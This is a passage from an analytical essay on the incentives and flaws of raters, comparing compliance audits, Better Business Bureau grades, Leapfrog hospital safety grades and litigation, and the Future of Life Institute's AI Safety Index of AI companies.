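Delve's answer could explain why two honest reports describe a password policy in the same words, if both companies bought the same template, but not why reports on companies with different staff and systems would contain the same test results. To settle the matter, someone independent would have to compare the evidence in the reports with the customers' own records, much as the engineers in Gujarat went back to the chimneys.

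Even if the accusations are false, this way of selling audits creates a risk. Suppose an auditor charges $5,000 for a report, and exposure of a false pass would cost it $10 million. If failing a company would lose the auditor only that one fee, a false pass is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 0.05%. But if a software company sends the auditor 200 customers a year and could send them all elsewhere, the auditor stands to lose $1 million in annual fees, and a false pass is profitable whenever the chance is below 10%. The auditor then has one very large client, like the rating agencies that depended on 12 arrangers for most of their subprime business.

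The software company's customer may not know that anything is wrong. IANS warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may be legally liable themselves. A small company could buy the software in good faith, show the resulting report to a hospital, and learn after a data breach that nobody had tested the small company's security.

### The case for paperwork

Defenders of management standards can fairly reply that nobody can check a practice until someone has written down what it is supposed to be. If a developer has no rule on who may approve a release, an auditor cannot find that it broke one, and an employee who objects has no rule to cite. Once the rule exists, auditors, staff, journalists and courts can compare it with what happened. Some graders of AI companies give credit for disclosure partly for this reason.

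Writing things down can also be a first step towards doing them. In Yin and Schmeidler's survey, about 60% of sites had no environmental management system until they began working towards the certificate, or had set one up less than a year before getting it. These sites tended to credit the certificate with more of their improvement than sites with older systems did. This is self-reported, but we would expect it if certification sometimes pushes managers to deal with a problem they had neglected.

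However, the benefit may come from the management system rather than the certificate. *The Promise of Different Types of Environmental Management Systems for Voluntary Governance* (2009) used an OECD survey of manufacturers in seven countries and tried to correct for selection. It linked both certified and uncertified systems to lower resource use. A company that wants to manage itself better may therefore gain much of the benefit without hiring a certifier. Certification is supposed to add proof for outsiders, but paper compliance undermines that proof.

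The Pacific Institute, an environmental research group, took a similar view of ISO 14001 when the standard was new. Its *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) said the standard would be an excellent tool if companies implemented it conscientiously, but could be counter-productive without transparency and accountability. The same concern applies to ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic's website offers the certificate and an overview of the standard, but neither would show a reader which records the auditors sampled, what faults they found or whether the company corrected them.

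## Letter grades for local businesses and hospitals

Companies have to apply for a certificate, but some raters grade firms that never asked to be graded. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American network of local bureaus that handle complaints about businesses, publishes grades from A+ to F. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit, grades hospitals from A to F. Both let anyone look up their grades free, and both take money from some of the firms they grade.

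Critics have accused both of "pay-to-play", which can mean three things. A firm may pay and get a better grade, it may pay to advertise a grade it already has, or it may get a worse grade because it refuses to take part, even if no money changes hands.

### How the BBB arrives at a letter

The BBB scores each business out of 100 and converts the score into a letter. An A+ starts at 97 and an A at 94. Better Business Bureau's *Overview of BBB Ratings* (2020) lists 13 elements, including these:

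| Element | Points |
|---|---|
| Few complaints, weighted by their age | up to 15 |
| No unanswered complaints | up to 40 |
| No unresolved complaints | up to 30 |
| No delay in resolving complaints | 5 |
| Time in business | up to 10 |
| Failing to address a pattern of complaints | up to −31 |
| Government action against the business | up to −34 for each action |
| Lacking a required licence | −41 |

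The first five elements add up to 100 points, 90 of which depend on complaints. A new business with no complaints could start with 90 points, enough for an A−, before the BBB knows anything about its work. A bad roofer can keep a high grade if customers never contact the BBB. A roofer who gets complaints but answers them all promptly also loses few points for them. The Better Business Bureau's *Learn more about the BBB ratings system* states that customer reviews do not count toward the rating and that a rating does not guarantee reliability.

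The grade depends partly on judgement. In reply to a consumer group's investigation, the Better Business Bureau (2020) described the grade as its opinion of what a customer is likely to experience. It said an algorithm calculates the letter from objective information and from "subjective determinations" based on the BBB's experience. For example, someone has to decide whether a firm has resolved a complaint if the customer is still unhappy.

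A business can also pay for accreditation. In 2009, about 400,000 of the four million companies in the BBB's database were accredited. Around that time, a blogger paid the Los Angeles bureau, which runs independently of the others, $425 for accreditation to see what would happen.

### When dues earned points

The blogger had registered a fake business under the name Hamas, after the Palestinian militant group. According to East Idaho News' *Better Business Bureau Gives Itself an ‘F’ in Los Angeles*, he said the bureau charged the credit card and accredited the business within twelve hours. The bureau also gave it an A−. Mother Jones' *Hamas Gets A- Rating from BBB* reported the stunt in July 2010, and ABC News included it in a television investigation that November.

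At the time, the BBB gave businesses rating points for paying dues. The Los Angeles Times had noticed the effect in 2009, writing that a random search of the database seemed to show that accredited businesses, even those with numerous complaints, very often had higher grades than unaccredited ones with spotless records (quoted in Media Matters' *Mother Jones*, 2010).

One business owner who worked with ABC's reporters saw her grade rise from C to A+ the day after she paid, according to Media Matters' *Paging Beck* (2010). The celebrity chef Wolfgang Puck, one of whose businesses had an F, said it was very difficult to get an A without paying.

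The overnight rise from C to A+ is better evidence than Puck's F, because little about the business except the payment is likely to have changed in a day. The rise is also hard to explain as a small bonus for members. A five-point bonus could have raised a business from 92 (A−) to 97 (A+), but not from a C to an A+. Either membership added many more points than that, or someone at the bureau reconsidered the rest of the score after the business paid.

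On 18 November 2010, days after the broadcast, Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, announced that the BBB had agreed to stop awarding points for dues. He was still concerned that the BBB lacked the resources to verify the information behind its ratings (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Announces BBB To Stop Awarding Ratings For Cash*, 2010). Ending the points for dues would not by itself have stopped the fake Hamas business from getting a good grade, since nobody had complained about it or checked that it existed.

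The BBB's national president, Steven Cox, promised an immediate investigation of the Los Angeles bureau, according to CtWatchdog's *Better Business Bureau To Investigate Los Angeles BBB Chapter*. The investigation took more than two years, and in 2013 the national organisation expelled the bureau, its largest, and took away its right to use the BBB name. LAist reports that the bureau's chairman had announced a week earlier that the bureau was resigning, and that he denied there were widespread problems. Cox's successor, Carrie Hurt, called ABC's story "painful but true".

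None of the 13 elements on the 2020 list covers accreditation or dues. The change removed the most direct way for a fee to raise a grade, but a local bureau still has a reason to keep its paying members happy, and its judgements can still affect their scores. Comparing the grades of members and non-members would not settle whether favouritism continues, because a business that pays to belong may also be quicker to answer the complaints a bureau forwards, and would then deserve its higher grade.

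Troutman's *Understanding BBB Ratings* (2025) discusses how lawyers at the American firm help clients manage and improve their grades. It identifies complaints as one of the main reasons companies lose points. This advice may get customers their refunds sooner, or it may just teach companies to close complaints in the way the formula rewards.

The BBB now warns businesses that it may give them a lower grade if they withhold information it asks for. Leapfrog took this approach much further with hospitals, which led to a lawsuit.

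### How Leapfrog grades a hospital

Leapfrog began surveying hospitals in 2001 and has published safety grades since 2012. It grades most general hospitals twice a year on up to 22 measures. Half of the grade comes from outcomes, such as infections, falls and surgical tools left inside patients. The other half comes from process and structural measures, which cover how a hospital works, such as whether doctors order drugs through a computer system that catches errors.

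Leapfrog takes some of its data from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance, and the rest from its own survey, which hospitals may decline to answer. If a hospital declines, Leapfrog can use federal data for the outcomes the survey would have supplied, but it has no substitute for seven of the process measures. Three of these concern "safe practices", including leadership culture and nursing. The other four cover computerised drug orders, bar codes to check that patients get the right medicine, specialist doctors in intensive care, and hand hygiene.

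The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) set out the weights that Leapfrog used from autumn 2024 in its ruling on the Tenet hospitals' lawsuit:

| Part of the grade | Hospital that answers the survey | Hospital that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 50% | 50% |
| Process measures from federal data | 15% | 19% |
| Drug orders, bar codes, intensive care and hand hygiene | 24% | 31% |
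| Safe practices | 11% | not counted |

Leapfrog does not grade a hospital that lacks scores for more than six process measures. A hospital that skipped the survey would lack seven, so Leapfrog could grade it only by filling in some of the missing scores.

Before autumn 2024, Leapfrog filled in a hospital's missing scores with its own recent ones. If the hospital had none, Leapfrog used the average of similar hospitals for drug orders, bar codes and hand hygiene. Under the new rule, a hospital with no score from the previous two rounds got the lowest score that any participating hospital had received on each of the four measures. These were 15, 25, 5 and 15 out of 100, for a total of 60 out of 400. The average participating hospital scored 362 in spring 2025, and no participating hospital had the lowest score on all four measures.

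A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a hospital scores 77 on both its outcomes and its federal process measures, and would score 90 on everything in the survey. An A starts at 80, a B at 70, a C at 60 and a D at 50.

| What the hospital does | Score on the four survey measures | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the survey | 90 | 81.6 | A |
| Does not answer, and gets the average of its peers | 90 | 81.0 | A |
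| Does not answer, and gets the lowest scores | 15 | 57.8 | D |

The patients are equally safe in all three cases. The example uses Leapfrog's real weights, but Leapfrog's real scores run from about 1.2 to 3.9, so the size of the drop would differ.

A self-reported answer can also move a hospital across a grade boundary. Hand hygiene counts for about 5% of the grade, according to The Leapfrog Group's *2026 Hospital Safety Grade Methodology Changes*. If a hospital's true total is 79 and it reports 100 for hand hygiene instead of the 75 it deserves, it gains 1.25 points and gets an A. The average score of 362 out of 400 may mean that participating hospitals do very well on these measures, or that some of them overrate themselves. The same doubt arises when graders of AI companies rely on the companies' survey answers.

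### What to do about a blank answer

Leapfrog had a sensible reason to abandon the old rule. If every hospital that declines the survey gets the average score, a below-average hospital scores higher by declining. If the hospital in the example deserved only 50 on the four measures, declining could raise its total from about 72 to 81 and its grade from a B to an A. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, estimated that the survey takes two weeks, so good hospitals would do that work while weaker ones got similar scores without it.

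Assigning the lowest score removes that temptation. It would also be roughly accurate if the hospitals that refused were mostly hiding bad results, which Leapfrog argued was likely. But a hospital may also refuse because it is short-staffed. The five hospitals that later sued had stopped answering during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021, the last time they answered, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures. Those answers don't prove that the hospitals were doing as well in 2024, but Leapfrog had no evidence that their score had fallen to 60.

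Leaving these hospitals ungraded avoids both errors, but lets a dangerous hospital escape a public F by not answering. An honest grader could choose any of these rules, but it matters that readers can tell which one it chose. The lawsuit depended largely on whether they could.

### The Florida hospitals' lawsuit

The five hospitals, near Palm Beach, belong to Tenet Healthcare, a for-profit chain. In spring 2024, three had a C and two had a D. A year later, under the new rule, two had a D and three had an F. They sued Leapfrog on 30 April 2025, accusing it of a "brazen pay-to-play scheme", the Miami Herald reported. Leapfrog replied that the hospitals were trying to suppress their grades and were performing far worse than others at protecting patients from errors.

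Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals on 6 March 2026. He found that Leapfrog's grading of hospitals that skip the survey was unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer-protection law.

Leapfrog's own emails provided much of the evidence against it. Patrick Romano, one of its expert advisers, had called the change a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation". Binder had written that the lowest score would be a "major incentive" to report. Leapfrog publicly credits its expert panel with guiding its methods, but the panel never voted on this change. Participation rose from 73% to 79% after the change, but it had already risen from 64% in 2023, so some of the growth may have had other causes.

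The argument that Leapfrog was deceptive rested on its website. Leapfrog claimed on one page that the grade reflected hospitals' safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey". It disclosed in a footnote that it had assigned some scores for lack of information, but a marketing professor hired by the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach the footnote. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained the scoring.

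It is less clear whether the penalty caused the D's and F's. Leapfrog's expert removed the four assigned scores, spread their weight over the remaining data and found that the hospitals' grades were still poor. The hospitals' expert gave them average scores on all seven missing measures and reached a different conclusion. The district court found the evidence inconclusive, though it noted that grades had dropped after the change and that an analysis by one of the hospitals' managers suggested the hospitals could have received C's.

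Both experts' methods depend on an assumption about answers nobody has. The hospitals' expert assumed the missing answers would have been average, which Leapfrog doubted. Leapfrog's expert avoided that assumption, but under Leapfrog's own rules a hospital missing all seven measures should have received no grade. The ruling means only that Leapfrog could not present a penalty for not answering as a measurement of safety, and the hospitals may well have been mediocre or worse.

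### After the ruling

The court ordered Leapfrog to withdraw the five hospitals' last three grades and notify everyone who had paid to license the grades. It also barred Leapfrog from grading those hospitals by any method that lowers a grade for missing answers. Leapfrog applied the change nationally, and in spring 2026 it marked 450 hospitals "Grade Not Assigned".

Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* (2026) reports that low grades then became much rarer. In autumn 2026 about 900 hospitals had an A, 774 a B, 655 a C, 35 a D and three an F, according to WLRN's *43 Florida hospitals earn Leapfrog's straight-A recognition for patient safety* (2026). About 38% of graded hospitals had an A. If another 450 hospitals had been graded and none had earned an A, the share would have been 32%. Comparing grades before and after the ruling could therefore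 make hospitals seem to have become safer only because some were left out.

Middlebrooks refused in June to reconsider, and Leapfrog took the case to a federal appeals court. Leapfrog argues in its September 2026 brief that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment and that the hospitals are using consumer law to silence a critic, according to WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026). News organisations have backed Leapfrog in the appeal, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*. After the ruling, Binder warned in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* that every kind of rating was potentially at risk, from Yelp's to Moody's.

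The free-speech argument has some force, because a rater that could be sued over every disputed weight in its formula would soon stop giving bad grades to anyone who could afford lawyers. But Leapfrog's website told patients that its grades came from a peer-reviewed method, which fits badly with calling them opinions. The judge found that nobody had peer-reviewed the 2024 method. A peer-reviewed article from 2013 described the original method, which was meant to have no penalty for missing data. The five hospitals want Leapfrog to pay $10.5 million for their lawyers, but the judge has put that request on hold until the appeals end.

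Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed his own suit against Leapfrog and Binder in November 2026. The suit repeats the complaint about the lowest scores and accuses Leapfrog of lying to patients about peer review (Mayer 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

### Paying to display an A

The attorney general's suit also attacks how Leapfrog earns money from its grades. A hospital must buy a licence to use Leapfrog's logo in its advertising. *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades* (Gay, 2026) reports the state's claims that licences cost between $6,700 and $29,900 a year and brought in over $4 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Leapfrog says the fees cover the cost of the survey and the grades, according to the Miami Herald. Leapfrog also offers hospitals a free press release template for announcing their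 grade.

Paying $29,900 for a licence does not raise a hospital's grade, whereas before the 2010 reform the BBB gave businesses points for paying their dues. A hospital can also avoid the lowest scores by answering the survey, without buying a licence. The hospitals' phrase "pay-to-play" therefore doesn't describe the penalty very well, because Leapfrog mainly wanted data and staff time from them.

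Licences can still bias a rater. Few hospitals will pay to advertise a D, so a rater that relies on licence income earns more when it gives more A's. Suppose half of all hospitals with an A buy a licence for $10,000 a year and nobody else does. Moving the boundary so that 100 more hospitals get an A would then bring in another $500,000 a year. A rater could inflate its grades in this way without favouring a particular client or making a corrupt deal. Nothing in the Florida ruling suggests that Leapfrog moved its boundaries for this reason, and Leapfrog kept them the same between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

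The court linked the grades to a different source of money, the fees that insurers and others pay to license Leapfrog's data. They paid between $7,500 and $252,607 in 2022. An internal document recommended raising participation in the survey so that customers would see the data as more complete and Leapfrog could defend its prices. The penalty could therefore earn Leapfrog money even if the penalised hospitals paid it nothing. Middlebrooks did not object to licensing itself, but concluded that Leapfrog seemed to have put revenue ahead of accurate grades. The state also alleges that a revenue shortfall preceded the 2024 change. Even if that is true, Leapfrog could also have wanted fuller data because they are more useful to patients.

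### Do the grades track harm?

Leapfrog's website cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that patients are twice as likely to die of a preventable problem at a hospital with a C, D or F as at one with an A. A Johns Hopkins institute also advises Leapfrog on its grades, so the estimate is not fully independent. Outcomes make up half of the grade, so hospitals with better grades should almost automatically have better outcomes. It is harder to tell whether the process measures and survey answers add any information.

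Federal star ratings offer a rough comparison for Leapfrog's letter grades. Becker's Hospital Review's *Star ratings of Leapfrog’s 34 straight-‘A’ and ‘F’ hospitals* covers 11 hospitals that had received an A in every round since 2012. Ten had a federal rating, all with four or five stars out of five. Of the 23 hospitals with an F, most had one or two stars and none had more than three. Stet News' *Tenet’s 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) makes a similar point about the hospitals that won in court.

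This suggests that Leapfrog's highest and lowest grades are not arbitrary, although Leapfrog and the star ratings both use federal data and would share any faults in it. The comparison is also only between the very best and the very worst hospitals. Most hospitals get an A, B or C, and the comparison doesn't help a patient choose between a B and a C.

The ruling cites *Hospital patient safety grades may misrepresent hospital performance* (Hwang and colleagues, 2014) as an early criticism of how Leapfrog treated hospitals that skipped the survey. Leapfrog told Tenet that such critiques were out of date because it revises its method every year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group releases Hospital Safety Grades, defying Tenet Healthcare legal threat* (2025). The reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to old studies that favour the grades.

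### Why publish a letter at all?

The graders' best argument is that people read letters and act on them. Few patients would study 22 measures before an operation, and most could not judge how much weight to give each. An F is easy to understand, and it can embarrass a hospital's managers into fixing a problem they would ignore in a private report, as Loblaw ignored the report on New Wave.

Evidence from the hospitals that were suing supports the claim that people act on grades. At West Boca Medical Center, walk-in visits to the emergency department fell by about 15% between 2024 and 2025, while ambulance arrivals fell by only 3%. A general fall in demand is unlikely to explain this, because walk-in patients choose their hospital and ambulance patients usually do not. At Delray Medical Center, walk-ins fell by 7 or 8% while ambulance arrivals rose by 6%. These figures come from the hospitals'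 executives, and a new clinic nearby could have had the same effect, but they fit what patients said. One man with an open finger fracture left West Boca against medical advice after his daughter looked up its grade, although the hospital had a specialist hand surgery unit.

If West Boca was unsafe, some of the patients who went elsewhere were better off, but if its F came mostly from an unanswered survey, they delayed their treatment for nothing. The more people act on a letter grade, the more good or harm it does, depending on whether it is right, and a patient in an emergency department has no time to check.

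## The AI Safety Index: letter grades without fees

The Better Business Bureau and Leapfrog both earn money from some of the organisations they grade. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies without charging them. It has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. The latest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies. Because the companies don't pay, any flaws in their grades must have a cause other than leniency towards a paying client.

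### From evidence to a letter

The institute mainly grades the companies with the most capable models, which it identifies from a public leaderboard called Arena. It also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why the French company Mistral joined the list in 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek had dropped out of the leaderboard's top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because DeepSeek was still investing heavily in advanced AI.

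The institute's staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Current harms covers results on standard safety tests (benchmarks) and incidents involving the company's products. Safety frameworks are the rules a company publishes for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The last two domains are information sharing and governance, which includes whistleblower protection.

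Most of the evidence is public and comes from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts, most of them academics, volunteered to grade the companies. Each reviewer gave a company one letter per domain, using a scale that defines each letter. In governance, for example, a B means defined roles with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency, and an F means no credible system of accountability. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

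The institute turns the letters into numbers using the American grade-point system, in which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. If three reviewers give a company's governance a B, a B− and a C+, its score for that domain is (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3) / 3, or 2.67. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally whether it contains four indicators or ten.

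### The grades for summer 2026

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December. The last column of the table shows the letter each company would have received in 2026 if the institute had rounded scores to the nearest letter value.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Summer grade if rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | B− |
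| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | D− |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | D− |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | – | F |

Existential safety was the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

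The changes in the top companies' scores are too small to mean much. Two of the eight winter reviewers had left and a new one had joined. If five reviewers grade each domain and a newcomer marks 0.3 lower than the person they replaced, every company's score falls by 0.06, twice OpenAI's fall. The institute had also added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

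The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to explain by such changes. xAI lost the most ground in governance and information sharing. It also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, so part of its fall may be due to the missing response rather than worse conduct. A missing response cannot explain DeepSeek's fall, because DeepSeek had not answered the winter survey either.

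### OpenAI's missing 0.02

OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The institute publishes the value of each letter but does not explain how it grades scores between them. It appears to give a letter only to companies that reach its full value, since all 17 overall scores in the two editions fit this rule. If it rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would have had a higher grade in 2026, and only Mistral would have failed.

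The domain grades fit the same rule. Meta received three D+ grades, a D−, a C− and an F. If these had been rounded to the nearest letter grade, the underlying scores could average at most about 1.26, but Meta's overall score was 1.32.

However, the report grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text of the results chapter.

The gap between the two letters is small. In a domain graded by three reviewers, the minimum in the winter edition, if one reviewer had given OpenAI a B− instead of a C+, its domain score would have risen by 0.13 and its overall score by 0.02, enough for an overall C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers disagreed by much more than this gap.

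The institute prints the scores beside the letters, so readers can see that OpenAI barely moved. But headlines and news summaries tend to give only the letters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, for instance, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Letters can also hide a lead within a domain. The institute reports that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that domain.

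### What a company can earn with paper

The 37 indicators differ in how much a company has to do to satisfy them. For some, it is enough to publish a document, sign a commitment or answer the survey. Others concern things a company must actually do, but the evidence comes mainly from the company's own account. For the rest, outsiders can run a test or consult the public record. Going by the institute's definitions, they divide roughly like this:

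| Domain | Document, signature or answer | Practice, mostly self-reported | Outside test or public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 8 |

A few indicators could go in another column. For example, a company's legal structure exists on paper but also binds its directors, so the table lists it as practice. The eight indicators in the last column are four sets of benchmarks, plus serious incidents, military work, the treatment of whistleblowers, and lobbying on AI safety laws.

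Documents, signatures and answers would make up about 45% of the overall score, and outside tests and public records about 17%, if reviewers weighted the indicators equally within each domain. Reviewers can choose other weights, and their comments suggest that some heavily discount documents, signatures and answers, but these are still most of the evidence they have.

Signed commitments are the easiest to satisfy without changing anything. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Z.ai and Mistral signed, but neither has published one. A reviewer called such commitments "generic and used only as a reference", though signing raised some companies' scores slightly.

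Reviewers also have trouble grading companies that disclose little. A developer that tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities but publishes nothing looks the same to them as one that runs no tests, and the institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. It leaves out some important subjects, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this information. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company that lied about its tests could get the same grade as one that ran them.

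The grades also depend on which model the institute examines. For Anthropic, the reviewers saw test results for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had already given a few organisations access to a more capable model, Mythos. A company's practices may be much the same for both models, but the more capable one is probably more dangerous.

### Promises and conduct

The reviewers repeatedly found that companies' conduct fell short of their written policies. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. The reviewers found similar mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. They also saw a gap between what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, conveys in public and how its parent company, Google, acts in politics, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy".

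The most serious example concerns pledges to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged in some form to stop if a model came near a danger threshold without adequate safeguards in place. By 2026, all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

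Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B−, the highest of the nine. Meta's rose from a D+ to a C−, OpenAI's stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's fell from a C+ to a C. The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clearer definitions and provision for outside review, and the change of panel may also have helped. Without knowing the weights, a reader cannot tell how much the retreat counted against the grade. But a company could evidently weaken the central promise in its framework and still get a better grade for the whole framework.

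Risk assessment has a similar gap. A human uplift trial compares what people can do with and without an AI model's help, which is probably the most direct test of whether the model makes them more dangerous. None of the nine companies ran one on the model the institute examined, although Anthropic had run trials on its previous model. The institute also found no mention of outside experts checking any company's own safety evaluations, yet three companies still received a C+.

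The documents are still useful. The reviewers could show that four companies had retreated from their pledges only because the companies had written them down. They can't make that comparison for a company that has never published a framework, such as DeepSeek, and it would be perverse to grade it higher for that. An index that ignored documents would also have very little to grade.

### A rater with a cause

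A rater that charges no fee still has other interests. The Future of Life Institute's projects include both the index and Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation that it launched in February 2026. When the winter edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants", Cumming (2025) reported for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

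Low grades can help a campaign for regulation, because the case for new laws would look weaker if every developer got an A. An advocacy group may therefore be tempted to choose indicators, reviewers or grade boundaries that make the whole industry look bad, unlike a bond-rating agency, which may be tempted to please its clients with high grades. The institute's rule of cutting scores at the lower bound, for instance, gives lower letters than rounding would. Nothing suggests that the institute chose the rule for that reason, and many schools would apply it too.

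The indicators also reflect the institute's own views. One is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. With equal weights, each would count for a sixtieth of the overall score, so raising one from an F to an A would add 0.07, more than three times OpenAI's shortfall.

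The statement probably has little effect. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but no leader of the other eight companies did, so it cannot have done much to separate those eight. Z.ai still got only a D for information sharing. Unlike Leapfrog under its old rule, the institute does not automatically give the lowest score for unanswered questions.

Axios notes that several panellists share the institute's concerns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, regularly warns that companies could lose control of advanced AI. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for regulation. Holding such views is different from being paid by the companies, and people who have thought hard about a danger are often the best at spotting it. Still, a panel of people who worried less would probably have given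 higher grades.

If the panel graded every company half a point too low, Anthropic would deserve 3.16, or a B, instead of a C+, but the ranking would stay the same. So a reader who suspects that the panel grades too harshly has more reason to doubt that every company is mediocre than to doubt that Anthropic does better than xAI.

A bias against one type of company would be more damaging because it could change the ranking. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that customers can modify the models and add their own safety controls. It considers this safer than letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the three Chinese companies in the index also release open models and also ranked in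 the bottom half.

Openness may account for some of Mistral's low score, but hardly for most of it. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. But Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models, and it has done neither. Tegmark said the institute had approached Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a reply.

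### Why the index may be worth having anyway

The institute has taken steps to limit its own influence. Its staff collect the evidence, but outside reviewers choose the grades. It sends every company the same survey and publishes the answers. A Chinese company may have few voluntary policies because the law already requires certain practices, so the institute also gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain.

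Most usefully, the index publishes the evidence sheets its reviewers worked from. A reader who thinks Meta deserved a better grade for its safety tests can look up what the reviewers saw and follow links to the original documents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually comes without any published evidence. Publishing the evidence makes selective use of it easier to catch, though it doesn't solve the problem of missing evidence.

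Individual grades are confidential, so a professor who may later want research funding or access from an AI company can give it an F without the company finding out. But this also means no one can check whether a reviewer graded a friend's company generously, or whether one severe reviewer pulled down an average.

Relying on volunteers also limits how much work the institute can ask for. In the winter edition, the evidence sheets covered 35 indicators at eight companies, or 280 entries, and the reviewers had ten days. Each reviewer graded only some of the domains, but could still hardly have investigated every claim. Charging no fee removes a temptation, but it also means there is no fee income to pay for deeper checking, just as the old fees in Gujarat were too low to pay for proper sampling.

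The main argument for the index is that competition may reward companies for putting profits ahead of safety. The Future of Life Institute hopes to counter this with "reputational pressure", by making the companies' practices visible and comparable. A company cannot escape the comparison by refusing to pay or withdrawing consent, as it could with a certificate. The institute still graded xAI after it stopped answering the survey.

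An unpaid rater can also examine whether companies pay their other evaluators. The 2026 survey included a question about companies' financial ties to the outside groups that test their models before release. OpenAI replied that it offers payment to all such groups, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the findings. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and says that payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. The reviewers counted these payments as a limit on the testers' independence.

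### Other unpaid ratings of AI developers

Several other groups have rated AI developers without being hired by them. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch tracks what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford published in 2023 and 2024, measured how much developers disclose about their models.

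These ratings can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they cover different things. In the AI Safety Index, Meta gets a D+ for risk assessment and Alibaba Cloud an F, but Alibaba Cloud gets a C− for current harms and Meta a D−. Meta would therefore rank higher with a rater that looked only at companies' safety testing, and lower with one that looked only at benchmarks and incidents. A transparency rating would favour a developer that openly described a weak safety programme over one that kept quiet about a strong one.

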